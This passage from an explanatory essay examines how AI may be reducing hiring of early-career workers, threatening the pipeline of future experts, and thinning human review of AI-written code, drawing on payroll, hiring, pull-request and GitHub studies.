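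The main rival explanation is remote work, which makes it harder to train beginners. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York think it accounts for much of the rise in young graduates' unemployment, according to the consultancy McKinsey. In March 2026, 5.6% of young graduates were unemployed, compared with 4.2% of all workers, according to the University of Minnesota Duluth's *You’ve got your degree–now what?*. Remote work can't easily explain the payroll results, though, because they held when Brynjolfsson and his co-authors left out jobs that can be done from home.

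*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations and found that heavy use of AI had no detectable effect on employment, although real wages grew more slowly. The employment result may be compatible with the payroll study, because Edlich and Slok looked at whole occupations. If a tenth of the people in an occupation are 22 to 25 and their number falls by 16%, total employment falls by only 1.6%, which is easy to miss. The results on pay do conflict, because Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that firms adjusted mostly by changing how many people they employed rather than their pay.

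AI has therefore probably reduced hiring of beginners in the occupations most exposed to it, but it is unlikely to explain most of the 1.5 million. It may not reduce overall employment. In June, Fortune reported a finding by the accounting firm PwC that companies that use AI heavily are adding staff faster than those least exposed to it. But PwC's results suggest that fewer of the new staff are beginners.

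### Where the next experts would come from

Hiring fewer beginners is a problem for the practitioners' argument even if AI never acquires judgment. Practitioners argue that judgment comes from experience, and professionals get much of their experience by doing junior work. Suppose a law firm hires ten trainees a year, and two of them become partners ten years later. If AI drafts the routine documents and the firm hires only five, it will eventually gain one partner a year, but that drop won't appear for ten years, and meanwhile the firm saves five salaries.

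Firms also save money by hiring people whom other firms have trained, because a trainee costs money for years and may then leave for a rival. If every firm does this, there will be too few experienced people to hire.

Software may already show early signs of this. *Young workers were sold AI as a shortcut* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that job postings for beginner developers have fallen by 27% in four years, while senior developers' pay has jumped. We would expect both if experience were becoming more valuable and firms had stopped paying for beginners to gain it. But the pandemic hiring boom was just ending four years ago, so some of the fall is probably a return to normal.

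McKinsey's *Rethinking early-career talent in the agentic organization* warns that companies could end up with too few capable leaders, because managers develop judgment through years of supervised practice, corrected mistakes and unusual cases. McKinsey sells advice on such problems, but the mechanism is plausible. Firms' response is much less clear. McKinsey recommends that they stop relying on beginners to pick up expertise informally, but there is little evidence yet on whether any other way of training them works. AI itself might help teach them. Customer-support staff who had learned from an AI assistant still worked faster during its outages than they had before using it, although support chats are much simpler than a partner's work.

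People may lose skills they already have. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that developers who rely on AI for long periods can become worse at evaluating, debugging and checking its output. The checking claim depends on that ability. However, most of the evidence comes from short studies, and the results are mixed. The students who built a web page with an AI agent understood less of their code, but could extend it unaided about as well as the others.

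### Programmers and the review of AI's code

Programming shows most clearly how checking changes when AI produces more work. Developers submit each change to a program as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. The reviewer looks for mistakes, and their comments also teach the author. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double the number of changes they completed. He and colleagues studied 802 of its developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

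| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target after ten months. Some of the increase came from everyone's output rising at once, so He and colleagues cannot tell how much of it AI caused. Developers who adopted AI increased their output about 1.5 times compared with colleagues in the same months, which puts AI's effect on the company between 1.5 times and the full increase of 2.09 times.

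The number of developers who reviewed changes grew only half as fast as the company needed, so the load on each reviewer doubled. For every 100 pull requests before the target, there were about 310 by April 2026. Reviewers commented on 39 of the original 100 and about 65 of the 310, so they were doing more real reviewing. But the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99.

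If those reviews had been catching many serious mistakes, developers should have had to reverse more changes afterwards, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. This is some evidence against the checking claim, at least for a company that has AI tools to take over part of the checking. He and colleagues consider it evidence only against a sudden drop in quality. Developers reverse a change when somebody notices a problem, so the figures would not include a security weakness that surfaces slowly or code that will be hard to modify in two years. The hiring-test notebooks that leaked the answer wouldn't have been reversed either, because nobody who made them noticed the leak.

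Other companies and volunteer projects also seem to review AI's code less closely. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open code from 224 organisations with AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with one. The gap disappeared once the analysis adjusted for how much each person contributed, so a few very active developers probably account for it. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that AI-assisted changes by people who did not own the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members. If some of those people are newcomers, they are missing review comments they would have learned from.

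Code reviewers also increasingly use AI. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used it to understand the changes or guide their review. A quarter used it to decide which changes deserved their attention, so AI may have selected the code to be checked even when a person reviewed it.

AI tools have increased coding activity much more than the output of finished software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Coding activity rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work on their own. According to MIT Sloan, the 180% increase led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases.

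Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the stages of production that still depend on people. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25. This number measures how easily one can stand in for the other, and zero would mean that neither can replace the other at all. In a standard formula for combining two inputs, with equal weight on each, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

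output = (½ × *A*⁻³ + ½ × *H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is AI's effort, *H* is human effort and both start at 1. Doubling AI's effort then raises output by 21%, and even unlimited AI effort raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but they show why people's share of the work can hold back a very fast machine.

The estimate describes how developers worked with these tools, and it could change if AI took over more of the stages, as it did when the company with the target gave AI most of the reviewing. The figures also don't show that review causes the delay. Testing, coordinating with colleagues and deciding what to build take time too, and much of that work needs no expert judgment. A release counts once whether it contains one new feature or ten, so the 30% may understate how much more developers delivered.

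Demand may be a tighter limit than code review. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate rise in new apps across four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total usage. If people already have the apps they want, reviewing code faster would not make them use more.
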